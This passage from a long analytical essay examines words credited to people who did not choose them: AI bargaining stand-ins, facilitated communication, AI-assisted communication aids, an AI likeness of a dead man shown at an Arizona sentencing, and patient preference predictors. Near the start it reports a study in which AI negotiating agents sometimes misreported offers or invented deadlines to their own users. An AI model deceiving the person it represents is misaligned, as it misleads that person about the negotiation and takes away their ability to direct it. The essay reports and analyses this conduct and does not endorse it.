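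Researchers have found similar patterns when AI systems bargain with each other. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), sellers that opened at $550 for a camera generally got higher prices than those that opened at $520, and prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared 1,080 simulated supply deals opened by the buyer with 1,080 opened by the seller. The buyer's opening payment strongly predicted the final one. When the seller opened, the correlation between first and last figures was only 0.381 for the payment and 0.164 for the quantity. The paper suggests that these correlations were weak because the sellers, not knowing which type of buyer they faced, opened with a quantity that suited an average buyer and adjusted it later. So an opening based on a group average can do little harm if someone who knows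 the real needs is there to push back. When a stand-in opens with such a figure, the person it represents is not there to correct it.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* studied negotiations in which agents could consult simulated users. These agents opened 0.30 standard deviations more aggressively on average than agents that had only a written description of the same user's preferences, though the effect varied between games and reversed in one of the seven. Higher opening claims went with higher payouts. The study also tested for "preference hardening", in which an agent presents something its user would merely like as a fixed limit. In 14.3% of games, agents that could consult their users treated them badly, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline.

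### A demand that becomes a ceiling

No absent person in these experiments returned after her stand-in had started bargaining and asked for more. The rent dispute can illustrate what might happen if she did. Suppose the stand-in now asks for a reduction as well as a payment plan. It reads in the file that the tenant is a hotel cleaner, assumes she needs a little help with money, and asks the landlord to take $300 off the $2,400 he claims. She would have asked for $1,200 off because she had no heating. The landlord offers no reduction, and the mediator tends to settle halfway between the two sides' opening positions. The stand-in therefore gets $150 off, when the tenant would have got $600.

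She hears about this the next day, before anyone has signed, and asks for $1,200. If the landlord and the mediator treat the $300 as her own demand, asking for more looks like bad faith. The most she can then get is $300, half of what she could have had by speaking first.

The stand-in has also given the landlord information. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The First-Offer Dilemma in Negotiations* lists two common worries about making the first offer, that it reveals how much a deal is worth to the speaker and that it narrows the range of possible agreements too early. Here the information is false, because $300 is a model's prediction of what a hotel cleaner would want, but the landlord can still use it as a reason to refuse anything higher.

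The mediator may instead accept that she never authorised the demand and let her start again. The old figure can still hold the result down. If w is the weight that the mediator unknowingly gives to the earlier result, the new reduction is

(1 − w) × 600 + w × 150.

If w is 0.4, she gets $420. To reach $600, she would have to ask for $1,800, three-quarters of the debt, and a demand that large might lose her the mediator's sympathy. She may do better by giving the mediator a reason to disregard the old figure. Galinsky and Mussweiler's result suggests that an anchor loses its effect when people think about information inconsistent with it, so her emails about the broken heating might help more than a complaint about the AI.

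If her absence would have led to a default judgment for the full $2,400, even the stand-in's $150 is a gain. If the mediator would have postponed the session until she could come, she would have opened with her own figure. Compared with that, the stand-in costs her $180 if she can start again and up to $450 if she can't.

The landlord had already named $2,400, so if the session went ahead with no one speaking for her, his figure would be the only anchor. A demand for $300 off at least shows the mediator that someone disputes the amount, which a payment plan for the full sum does not.

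## Words credited to people who cannot correct them

The tenant can return the next day and say that the $300 was never her figure. Someone who has died, or who cannot speak or write, cannot disown words credited to her, and listeners may have nothing of her own to compare them with. The longest record of what can go wrong comes from facilitated communication, in which a helper (the facilitator) supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person types or points to letters. It raises the same question of who chose the words, though it involves no AI.

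### Typing with a supported hand

Crossley first used facilitated communication in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, with teenagers who had cerebral palsy, according to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a 2021 case report. The method spread to people with autism or intellectual disability, whose typed messages seemed to reveal unexpected abilities. The hope was that they had understood language all along and needed help only with the movements. *Perspective*, a 2022 defence of the method, describes support that ranges from holding the person's hand to sitting nearby without touching. The facilitator was meant to withdraw this support as the person grew more skilled, until they could type independently.

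The facilitator also had to restrain impulsive typing, which meant deciding which movements the person intended. If the letters so far are M-O-T and the hand drifts towards B, a facilitator who expects "mother" may sincerely believe the B is a mistake.

In everyday use, the facilitator usually knows what the person might want to say, so an observer cannot tell which of them chooses the words. Researchers therefore gave the two people different information. Wheeler and colleagues (1993), in *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, tested 12 people with autism and nine facilitators at an institution in New York State. Each person had to name or describe a picture. On some trials the facilitator could not see the picture, and on others the person typed without help. On a third set of trials, both saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes not. If the person sees a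 key and the facilitator sees a cup, the typed word indicates who chose it.

When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the picture the facilitator saw. Nobody could do the task without a facilitator. The facilitators did not know that they were choosing the words. The method may have convinced so many people because, when the pictures matched, a facilitator who unknowingly typed what she saw would seem to have helped the person answer.

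Other teams reached the same result using screens, earphones or blindfolds, or by giving the person a message to pass on to a facilitator who had not heard it. In one experiment, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, ten people with autism, aged 14 to 51, typed with no help, partial help and full help. The facilitator knew the answer on half of the trials. Nobody gave a correct answer independently of what the facilitator knew.

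Such failures cannot prove that a person never chooses a word. If she chose one answer in ten, and the trials were independent, she would still fail 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But choosing one answer in ten would not justify treating a whole message as hers. Stress might also explain some failures, since someone who communicates at home might freeze in a test. It could account for blanks and wrong guesses, but not for typing "cup" when only the facilitator had seen a cup.

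The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), which represents US speech-language pathologists, adopted a position on facilitated communication (FC) in 2018 after a year-long process based on systematic reviews of the research. ASHA's *A Number of Organizations Caution Against Use of FC and RPM* calls FC "a discredited technique that should not be used". ASHA found no scientific evidence that FC is valid, and extensive evidence, from several countries and over several decades, that facilitators write the messages.

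### Decisions based on the messages

Disability Scoop's *Speech Professionals Denounce Controversial Communication Methods* describes a couple whose autistic daughter typed, through a facilitator, that they had sexually abused her. The authorities jailed the parents and put the children in foster care for months before police and prosecutors admitted that she could not communicate at all. Without the facilitator, there would have been no accusation and the girl would have stayed at home. Cases like this may also make it harder for non-speaking children who really have been abused to be taken seriously.

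A message can also benefit the person it is credited to, even if someone else wrote it. *Evidence of Authorship* mentions a girl with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disability who asked, through a facilitator, to leave her institution and study at a school, which a court allowed. Even if the facilitator wrote the request, the girl may have been happier outside. A judge could have considered whether the institution was good for her without settling who wrote the message, but without the message, perhaps nobody would have brought the matter to court. This is the strongest argument for a false voice, and it depends on how bad the person's situation would have been without one. ASHA's *Facilitated Communication* (2018) nonetheless concludes that the method's risks outweigh any anecdotal reports of benefit.

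Most of the decisions at stake are less dramatic. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, published on a website that opposes facilitated communication, lists changes to a person's living arrangements, medication, training and work. Care staff are supposed to plan these around what the person wants. If they accept the typed messages as the person's wishes, they will plan around what the facilitator supposes the person wants and have no reason to look further. The site quotes Stephen Camarata's view that autistic people who use communication aids have "a right to message authorship protections".

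The messages can also lead people to overlook what a person does manage to express. Someone who writes none of the words credited to her may still push away a plate, look towards a door or learn to choose between two pictures. These signals carry less detail than typed sentences, and people who believe the sentences may explain the signals away. If a woman has apparently typed that she likes her new room, staff may put her refusal to enter it down to a body that she can't control. Without the typing, they would have had only her refusal to go on, and they might have understood it. Facilitated typing also takes up hours that she could spend learning a method she could use alone. In an announcement carried by AudiologyOnline (2018), ASHA urges the use of effective communication aids instead.

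### The dispute over letterboards

In newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper typically holds up a board of letters and prompts the person to point. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* (2018) does not recommend that method, because people become dependent on the prompts and it lacks scientific validity. ASHA's wording is milder than it is for facilitated communication, which failed many controlled tests. Part of the case against letterboards is instead that nobody has shown they work.

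The National Council on Severe Autism opposes even holding the letterboard for a person, which it treats as a kind of facilitation. A helper who never touches the person can still shift the board slightly, or stop prompting once the expected letter comes up.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) rejects both of ASHA's positions. It argues that ASHA relied on incomplete or absent evidence, developed the positions without self-advocates, and presumed every message typed or spelled in these ways to be someone else's. It fears that the positions will lead to further limits on non-speaking people's right to communicate. The objection is strong for anyone who does write her own messages, because ASHA's presumption would, like a caricature, replace her words with a judgement about a group.

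Some researchers have looked for other evidence of who writes the messages. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) argues that users add a style of their own. The 2021 case report used accelerometers, which record movement, to study authorship. Neither kind of evidence can replace a blinded test, because a facilitator may unknowingly write in a different style for each person, and a person may move her own hand in a direction that the facilitator's touch suggested.

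Testing each person separately would answer part of ASAN's objection. While the helper is out of the room, someone the person trusts could show her a picture or tell her some news, and the helper could then return and help her pass it on. This could be repeated on several relaxed occasions. If she succeeds, the helper's presence is no longer a good reason to dismiss what she types. If she fails, an accusation or a change of home needs other evidence, though she may still have things to say that this method does not convey.

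### Sentences suggested by a communication aid

Many disabled people can choose words without a helper, for example by looking at letters on a screen while a device tracks their eyes and speaks the result. Such aids are a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). Their main problem is speed. *It's Complicated* (2026) reports that typing can be as slow as two words a minute, and that the delays disrupt conversation and can lead listeners to think badly of the user. At that rate an eight-word sentence takes four minutes. By then the others may have changed the subject, so without an AI's words the user often can't reply in time.

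Older aids suggest the next letter or word based on how often letters or words follow one another. Language models can do this better, and developers have long wanted aids that predict whole sentences. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites speeds of up to 30.4 words a minute with word predictions from a language model. Typing speed depends heavily on the user and the device, so this figure can't be used to predict the gain for someone who types two words a minute.

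The same paper describes a system by Cai and colleagues in which users type only the first letter of each word and a language model works out the rest from the conversation. The letters I-W-L-T-G-O-A-L could stand for "I would like to go outside after lunch", which saves 30 of 38 keystrokes. They could also stand for "I would like to go out a lot". Both are fluent and plausible, so a listener would not notice if the model picked the wrong one.

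Models may also suggest things the user would not say, because the text they usually learn from can differ from what people want to say through an aid. In 2011, Vertanen and Kristensson tried to address this by having crowd workers invent AAC messages and then selecting training sentences that resembled them. This improved predictions on similar test messages. But invented messages are an outsider's idea of what a disabled person says. AI personas of identity groups likewise resembled outsiders' imitations of those groups. The invented messages help less when a user wants to say something the crowd workers did not think of.

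Training a model on the user's own messages should help, but *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person account by a man who uses a communication aid, describes problems with one such model. He found that it amplified some parts of his identity and muted others, and that its suggestions sometimes brought up private details in the wrong setting. One man's experience cannot show how common these problems are, but he could notice them because he saw the suggestions before anyone else did.

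That chance to refuse a sentence is the main difference from facilitated typing, but refusing takes time. Suppose that typing a sentence takes T seconds, reading the suggestions takes t seconds, and the list contains an acceptable sentence with probability q. The average time with suggestions is

t + (1 − q)T,

which is less than T whenever q is greater than t/T. If typing takes four minutes and reading takes 15 seconds, the suggestions save time as long as they suit the user more than about 6% of the time. Someone who can type the same sentence in 16 seconds would need them to suit her about 94% of the time.

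Slow typists therefore gain the most, even from mostly poor suggestions. They also have the most reason to accept a sentence that is not quite right, since the alternative is another four minutes of typing. The British writers who checked AI versions of their opinions seldom edited them, even though most people can edit a paragraph far faster than someone who types with her eyes. An aid could make it easier to refuse a suggestion by letting the user replace a single word, or by giving her a button that says "That's not exactly what I mean" while she types a correction.

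Many laboratory tests assign participants something to say, so they reveal little about how often users settle for the wrong words. *It's Complicated* suggests longer studies in which people review logs of their own conversations and rate the accuracy of the AI-assisted sentences and how much control they kept. Users who review their logs can also tell listeners which sentences they didn't mean.

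### A dead man's likeness in court

Christopher Pelkey could not approve the words an AI likeness of him spoke to an Arizona court in May 2025, because he had been dead for more than three years. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting him during a road rage confrontation. Before sentencing, nine of Pelkey's relatives and friends described their loss. The family then played a video in which Pelkey's image spoke in a copy of his voice. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that his sister, Stacey Wales, had the idea after struggling to work out what he would say.

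Wales wrote the words herself and wanted them to sway the judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes at length from the later appeal ruling. AI supplied the face and the voice. The likeness presented one relative's idea of Pelkey in the first person. It was not a caricature, because nobody had guessed his views from his age, job or religion.

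The video began with a statement that the speaker was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. The script later called the video "a true representation" of who he was and included the line "I believe in forgiveness". The judge, Todd Lang, responded, "I loved that AI." He said he felt it was genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted the character he had heard about that day.

Prosecutors had asked for nine years for manslaughter and the defence for seven. Lang imposed 10.5 years, the standard term, which was also the longest available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangering others. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that Lang let the two terms run at the same time, though prosecutors had wanted one to follow the other. According to his lawyer, Horcasitas would therefore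 serve less time in total than prosecutors had requested.

Nobody can isolate the video's effect on this sentence. Lang went below the prosecution's request overall but above its request for manslaughter, even though a message of forgiveness might be expected to make a judge more lenient. The video may have made him feel the loss of a forgiving man more keenly, or the nine people who spoke before it may have led him to the same term anyway.

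The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but threw out the sentence. It could not tell exactly how the video had affected Lang's decision, but it had no doubt that the video had played a part and made the sentencing unfair. The real footage of Pelkey in the video was permissible. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the rest was unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as Pelkey's own, and that disclosing the use of AI did not fix this. By late October, prosecutors were appealing to the state's supreme court (KJZZ, *AI video of his victim played during trial*, 2026), so the order for a new sentence may not stand.

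The state had defended the video, arguing that Wales was close to her brother and that the script agreed with a statement he had written himself, which another relative had read to the court. Wales also points out that no jury saw the video and that Lang spoke for about half an hour. In ABC15's *Defense attorney appeals after AI video used in court sentencing*, the defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, complained of "putting words in his mouth", but the defence had not objected at the hearing. On appeal, another lawyer for Horcasitas argued that he had no meaningful opportunity to rebut the video. It is harder for a lawyer to point out that an account is only a sister's belief when her dead brother appears to be speaking.

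Wales has said she is ready to read the same words, which she wrote, in her own voice at a new hearing, so only the apparent speaker would change. The appeal court thought the AI likeness had added more than emotion, because it "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey would have said.

An AI stand-in's words can therefore carry false authority even when people know that an AI is speaking. Lang knew that he was watching AI and still treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's, whereas facilitated messages misled people who did not know who was writing, including the facilitators themselves. Listeners in other settings have discounted what an AI said for someone. Lang had just heard people who loved Pelkey describe him, and he may have found the likeness persuasive because it matched their descriptions.

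### When silence is better

Crediting a person with words that are not hers is worse for her than crediting her with none when others believe the words, the words replace something she has really said or shown, and she cannot disown them. The woman who refuses to enter her new room is in this position if staff trust the typed messages more than her behaviour. The girl who left her institution may not have been, because the typed request had little to replace if nobody there was paying attention to her gestures. The user of a communication aid can usually refuse a suggested sentence or correct it afterwards, so a wrong suggestion seldom leaves her worse off than having no suggestions. She is less protected when she is too tired to type a correction or when someone acts on the sentence at once.

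Pelkey's case fits less neatly. He could not disown the words and the judge believed them, but his relatives had already spoken, and the court had also heard a statement he really wrote. The invented speech did not replace that statement, although the judge said he loved the invented one. Horcasitas had the most to lose, just as the parents in the abuse case suffered from words credited to their daughter. A test that considers only the person spoken for would overlook both Horcasitas and the parents. People whom the words may harm need a chance to question whoever actually wrote them.

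People who invent words for someone else can often say the useful part in their own name instead. Wales can tell a judge that she thinks her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, and the family of a patient who has lost capacity can say what they think he would want. A care worker can say, "I think she wants to go outside," and then open the door to see whether she goes.

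## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to choose a treatment, doctors usually ask the family what the patient would have wanted. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to make an important decision when one came up. An injury, a stroke or delirium (sudden severe confusion) can remove that capacity for a few days or for good.

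### Who decides

Doctors first look for anything the patient said or wrote about treatment while he could still decide. Ideally they find an advance directive, a document that sets out what he wants and who should decide for him. Most people never write one, and many directives do not cover the situation that arises. The next standard is substituted judgment, under which a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the choice the patient would have made. If nobody knows him well enough to do that, the standard is best interests, meaning what a reasonable person would judge to benefit him most. The two standards can conflict, as when a Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding heavily would certainly refuse a transfusion that most reasonable people would accept.

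Most American states list the relatives doctors should turn to if a patient has not named anyone (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Some patients have nobody on the list. An "unrepresented patient" is one who lacks capacity and has no advance directive or surrogate, such as a man an ambulance crew finds unconscious and nobody visits. Depending on where he is, the treating doctors, the doctors together with an ethics committee, or a court-appointed guardian may decide for him. Whoever decides generally goes by the patient's best interests. Doctors treat first in an emergency, and stopping takes a further decision, so treatment usually continues by default.

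Between a quarter and a third of adult inpatients lack capacity, but fewer are unrepresented, because some have a directive on file or a spouse at the bedside.

### From group statistics to personal records

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed that doctors could use a computer to look up what similar people want. In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, he probably would too.

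Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this into the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about what treatment they would want in various situations and record traits such as age, gender, education and religion. A program would then use the correlations between traits and preferences to estimate what a new patient would want. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family, determine the treatment unless a surrogate objects, or determine the treatment unless there is a compelling reason to think the estimate contradicts the patient's values.

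Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They begin with S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A demographic predictor might predict that she would refuse it, because most young women like her would. Earp and colleagues would instead fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on S's own emails and posts, her health records and any answers she had given to questions about treatment. That model might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue.

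Both ideas are still at the research stage. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal. They blame designs that compute a few general preferences and ignore how decisions happen in a particular ward.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether his daughter guessed correctly, so they test surrogates on hypothetical cases. In one, a patient imagines that he has been in a coma for months after a stroke, is unlikely to wake up and needs a machine to breathe. He says whether he would want doctors to restart his heart if it stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts his answer. Shalowitz and colleagues report that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 16 studies of 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.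 Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and doctors did worse than either.

Talking about treatment beforehand did not help in those studies, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review with a median agreement of 71%, includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy.

Surrogates' 68% accuracy is clearly better than the 50% a coin toss would get on a yes-or-no question, although Earp and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the accuracy of surrogates "seems to hover around chance". A harder test is whether surrogates beat a rule that uses no information about the person. Shalowitz and colleagues built one from American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and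 communicate, and would refuse it otherwise.

| Who or what made the prediction | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 151 scenarios in 16 studies | 68% |
| Surrogates | Selected, mostly easier scenarios | 78.4% |
| The simple rule | The same selected scenarios | 78.5% |
| Best machine-learning model | Resuscitation only, Swiss survey | 70.6% |

In these easier cases, surrogates who knew the patient did no better than a rule that knew only what most Americans want.

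The last row comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. They used answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data in health records, and a third added information about the person's preferences. The team split the data into five parts and tested each part with a model trained only on the other four. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. About 800 participants had a partner who also answered, according to the podcast Code & Cure.

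The comparison with partners is the fairest, because the models and the partners predicted the same kind of answer in the same population. Comparing 70.6% with the surrogates' 68% is much less informative, because the surrogates answered questions about comas, strokes and many kinds of treatment, while the models answered only one question. The score also depends on how evenly opinion is divided. A program that answers yes for everyone scores 65% if 65% of the sample want CPR, and 90% if 90% do.

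A prediction can also match a preference that rests on a mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older people in Switzerland who overestimated how many patients survive CPR were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers may correctly predict that a man would want CPR, even though he might have refused it if a doctor had told him the odds.

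This matters for the personalised predictor because its designers now want it to predict the treatment that best fits a person's deeper values, rather than the one he would actually have chosen. They agreed with one critic on this aim in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), their April 2026 reply to all the criticism they knew of. A patient with a morbid fear of needles, for example, might have refused a drip that he had every other reason to accept. But the tests described so far all score a prediction against what people say they would choose, so a predictor that discounted the fear of needles would score lower.

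Earp and colleagues also suggest that a longer AI interview about medical values could do much better than surrogates, because agents built from interviews reached about 85% in the study by Park and colleagues. That figure is the agents' accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The surrogates' 68% isn't adjusted this way, so the comparable figure is the agents' unadjusted score, which is 69.4% in the study's revised results. Even that score comes from questions about social attitudes rather than medical choices.

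A group in Singapore that includes some of the same researchers has started building a personalised predictor. It learns from a person's choices in medical scenarios and shows which values led to each suggestion. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This result is hard to judge without the number of participants, and the agreement would be weaker evidence if they saw the system's suggestion before answering.

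### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose doctors withhold antibiotics from the man with the PhD because most educated men like him would refuse them, and he would have refused too. Some philosophers hold that the doctors have still failed to respect him. On the strictest version of this view, a decision made for someone should rest only on reasons he accepted or would have accepted. The man's education helps predict his choice, but it would hardly have been his reason for refusing, whereas dread of a long decline might have been.

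Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment, even if nobody can say why. That seems right when the alternative is to act against his wishes. But their answer does not remove the objection, because a person may also care how others decide for him. Some people would rather have a daughter decide, even if she sometimes guesses wrong, than a more accurate program. Many people apparently do not mind a program being involved, though. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want a predictor to play a part if an accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% were against it.

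The worry about unusual patients is more serious. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues surveyed 400 German doctors for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024). One doctor wrote that statistical programs risk depicting only the peak of the bell curve. Another feared discrimination against disabled people, because many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A predictor trained mostly on healthy people's answers could make the same mistake about disabled patients, much as AI personas have repeated outsiders' ideas of the groups they imitate.

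Two equally accurate methods can therefore affect people very differently. The simple American rule and the human surrogates were each right in about 78% of cases. But within each scenario, the rule is wrong about everyone who disagrees with the majority and nobody else. Doctors following it would let a man die in a permanent coma even if his religion forbade it and he had told his whole family so. His wife would be unlikely to make that mistake, though she might make others.

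The personalised predictor should help such patients and draw on reasons they actually gave. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it cannot do this reliably. Her example is Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice wrote to a friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse, the doctors can learn more from the message than from a model's summary because they can see when she wrote it and to whom. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. It then does the same as a demographic predictor, but its answer appears to be based on personal knowledge of Alice. This could give the answer false authority, especially if the model imitates her way of writing, whereas a percentage for people of her age is clearly a group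 statistic.

Alice may also have left conflicting evidence. Suppose that for years she repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, but recently confided to a friend that she had begun to doubt it. A model trained on all her messages will probably give more weight to the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would show the family Alice's own words on both sides, with dates and sources. However, searching her private messages could also reveal an affair or a loss of faith that she had kept from her family.

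Earp and colleagues regard a model's tendency to fall back on its general training as a technical problem that experiments with fine-tuning can address. Fine-tuning may work for Alice's doubts, which are in the data but outnumbered, but no training method can recover a view that nobody recorded. Marchegiani also draws too sharp a line between clear evidence and none. A hundred small remarks about independence, pain and family might together indicate something about Alice's wishes even if none settles the question, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative with a list of quotations. Nobody has yet tested the two approaches on the same patients.

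### How accurate a predictor has to be

Earp and colleagues tell critics who demand certainty that no surrogate offers it, and that predictors should be compared with the methods doctors actually use. In 2024 they suggested that a predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. The critics answer that it must also justify its costs, and that a tool used to question a family's judgment or settle its disagreements should be demonstrably better than the family. Earp and colleagues now accept that their case is strongest if predictors are much more accurate. But they maintain that a predictor no better than a relative could still be faster, ease the burden on the family, and help patients who have no relatives.

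A predictor should be compared with the available alternatives, but the standard it must meet differs for each one. A loving daughter might be right about her father's wishes 68% of the time, and a predictor 71%. If their errors are independent and equally common whether the true answer is yes or no, they will agree in 58% of cases and be right in 84% of those. In the other 42%, the predictor will be right 54% of the time and the daughter 46%. That difference is far too small to justify overruling her, particularly if her father would have wanted her to decide. Their agreement is more useful than the predictor's slight lead, since it could reassure her that the burden is not hers alone. The 84% is probably too high, though, because both are likely to misjudge the same unusual patients.

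If a stranger would otherwise decide, a predictor can be less accurate and still improve on the alternative. Doctors guess patients' wishes less accurately than relatives do, and the doctor of a patient with no representative may never have heard him speak. But a stranger can also look for people who knew the patient. In an hour on the telephone, a hospital social worker might find a neighbour, a priest or a family doctor who remembers what the patient said about dying, and that could be more useful than a prediction.

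An unrepresented patient may also be the hardest person to predict. Someone without family or friends may leave few messages, so a personalised predictor would have little to work with beyond his age and medical record. He also has nobody to notice a mistake. A rule that lets a prediction stand unless a surrogate objects can protect a married patient, but it makes the prediction final for a patient who has no surrogate. A hospital could appoint someone to argue against each prediction in such cases, although that person would not know the patient.

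A fixed default sets a third standard, because its errors all go in one direction. Suppose that 65 of 100 patients would want CPR and 35 would refuse it. If doctors try to resuscitate everyone, 65 get what they want. An invented predictor with about the accuracy of the best Swiss model correctly identifies 55 of the 65 and 16 of the 35, so it is right 71 times. Following it would honour 16 refusals that the default ignores, but it would also deny CPR to ten people who wanted it. Let W be the harm of giving someone unwanted CPR and L the harm of denying it to someone who wants it. The predictor improves on the default only if

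16W > 10L,

or in other words if L is less than 1.6 times W. Anyone who thinks that denying wanted CPR is twice as bad as giving unwanted CPR should keep the default, even though the predictor is more accurate.

A predictor that reports how sure it is could do better. If r is the probability that a particular patient would refuse, withholding treatment does less expected harm than giving it when

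r > L / (L + W).

If L is twice W, r must be above 67%, and if L is ten times W, r must be above 91%. Applying these thresholds requires reported probabilities that are reliable for patients like him, which an overall accuracy figure does not show. The demographic predictor's figure for educated men is 90%, but it might be much lower for the devout among them.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Many patients recover the ability to decide. If a woman with delirium needs an operation that can safely wait a week, her doctors can ask her what she wants once her mind clears, which is better than relying on even an excellent predictor.

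Doctors can often stop emergency treatment later. They can put an unconscious man on a ventilator tonight and withdraw it on Friday if his brother brings a directive that refuses it. If they wrongly predict that he wants treatment, he gets some days of unwanted care, but if they wrongly predict that he would refuse it, he dies. This raises L relative to W, so the case for withholding treatment has to be much stronger on the first night than a month later, when relatives have had time to come forward and the doctors know how likely he is to recover.

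Continuing treatment can also do lasting harm. An amputation is permanent, and a resuscitated patient may survive for years in a state he dreaded more than death. After six months with little recovery, waiting is no longer a neutral choice for S. She might have wanted or refused each further month of tube feeding, and she is not expected to be able to say which.

Deaths also distort the evidence on whether predictors work. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes early work at Harborview, an American hospital, where a researcher named Ahmad hopes to build models that correctly predict patients' preferences about two-thirds of the time. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. If doctors wrongly predict that a man would refuse treatment and let him die, the mistake never shows up in the data, whereas a man treated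 against his wishes can tell them so if he recovers. A hospital that relied on such feedback could believe that its predictions of refusal were nearly always right.

Survivors' answers are also imperfect evidence of what they would have wanted before they fell ill, because, as Earp and colleagues note, the illness may have changed their views. End-of-life preferences also change without a serious illness. A review of earlier research found that most patients' wishes were stable but that about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are about to lose capacity, then asking them again if they recover. This would show how much of a predictor's error comes from people changing their minds.

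### Letting the person edit the prediction

A healthy person can correct a prediction before anyone relies on it. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that their predictor fill in a draft advance directive, which the person then edits and approves. They see this as an additional use for the predictor, but it addresses more of the objections than the original use does. Alice could delete a statement that reflects her old church's teaching and not her own belief. A patient who overestimates how often CPR works could discuss the real odds with a doctor before signing.

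Approval also changes the document's status. Funer and Hempeler draw on an older argument that signing an advance directive is itself a decision, as well as evidence of what the patient wants. Even a perfectly accurate prediction only describes a decision the patient never made. Funer and Hempeler would therefore put more effort into digital tools that help people plan ahead, and keep predictors for cases where planning has failed.

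The signature means less if the person hardly reads the draft. British writers seldom edited AI versions of their own opinions, and a form about comas and feeding tubes is less pleasant to check than a paragraph about politics. A predicted answer may also anchor someone who has never thought about the question. If he answers first, he can concentrate on where the prediction differs. The form could leave a question blank if the predictor has little information. Since wishes change, it could also ask him to review his answers every few years or after a serious diagnosis.

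Better drafts will not fix every problem with directives. Earp and colleagues themselves cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead affects medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Automatic drafting could help a great deal if the cause is that few people complete a form, but a computer-drafted directive will fail in the same way if the cause is that doctors cannot find the form or that it doesn't fit the case in front of them.

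People growing old alone have the most to gain, and the Singapore team also hopes to help them. A widower with no children can still say what he wants, and once he has signed a directive, he no longer meets the definition of an unrepresented patient. He can also use it to name a friend or neighbour as his surrogate, who could then answer questions that neither the directive nor the predictor covers.

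## People bound by lawsuits others fought for them

A court judgment is meant to last, unlike a medical treatment, which doctors can often stop once the patient wakes up and objects. Judges have therefore had to decide when a judgment binds people who took no part in the case. The main American cases don't involve AI, but they show how having a representative can leave someone worse off than having none.

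### The usual rule

A final judgment stops the losing side from trying again, which lawyers call preclusion. Claim preclusion rules out a second lawsuit over the same claim, even if it raises new arguments. Issue preclusion stops people from reopening a question a court has already decided, even in a lawsuit about something else.

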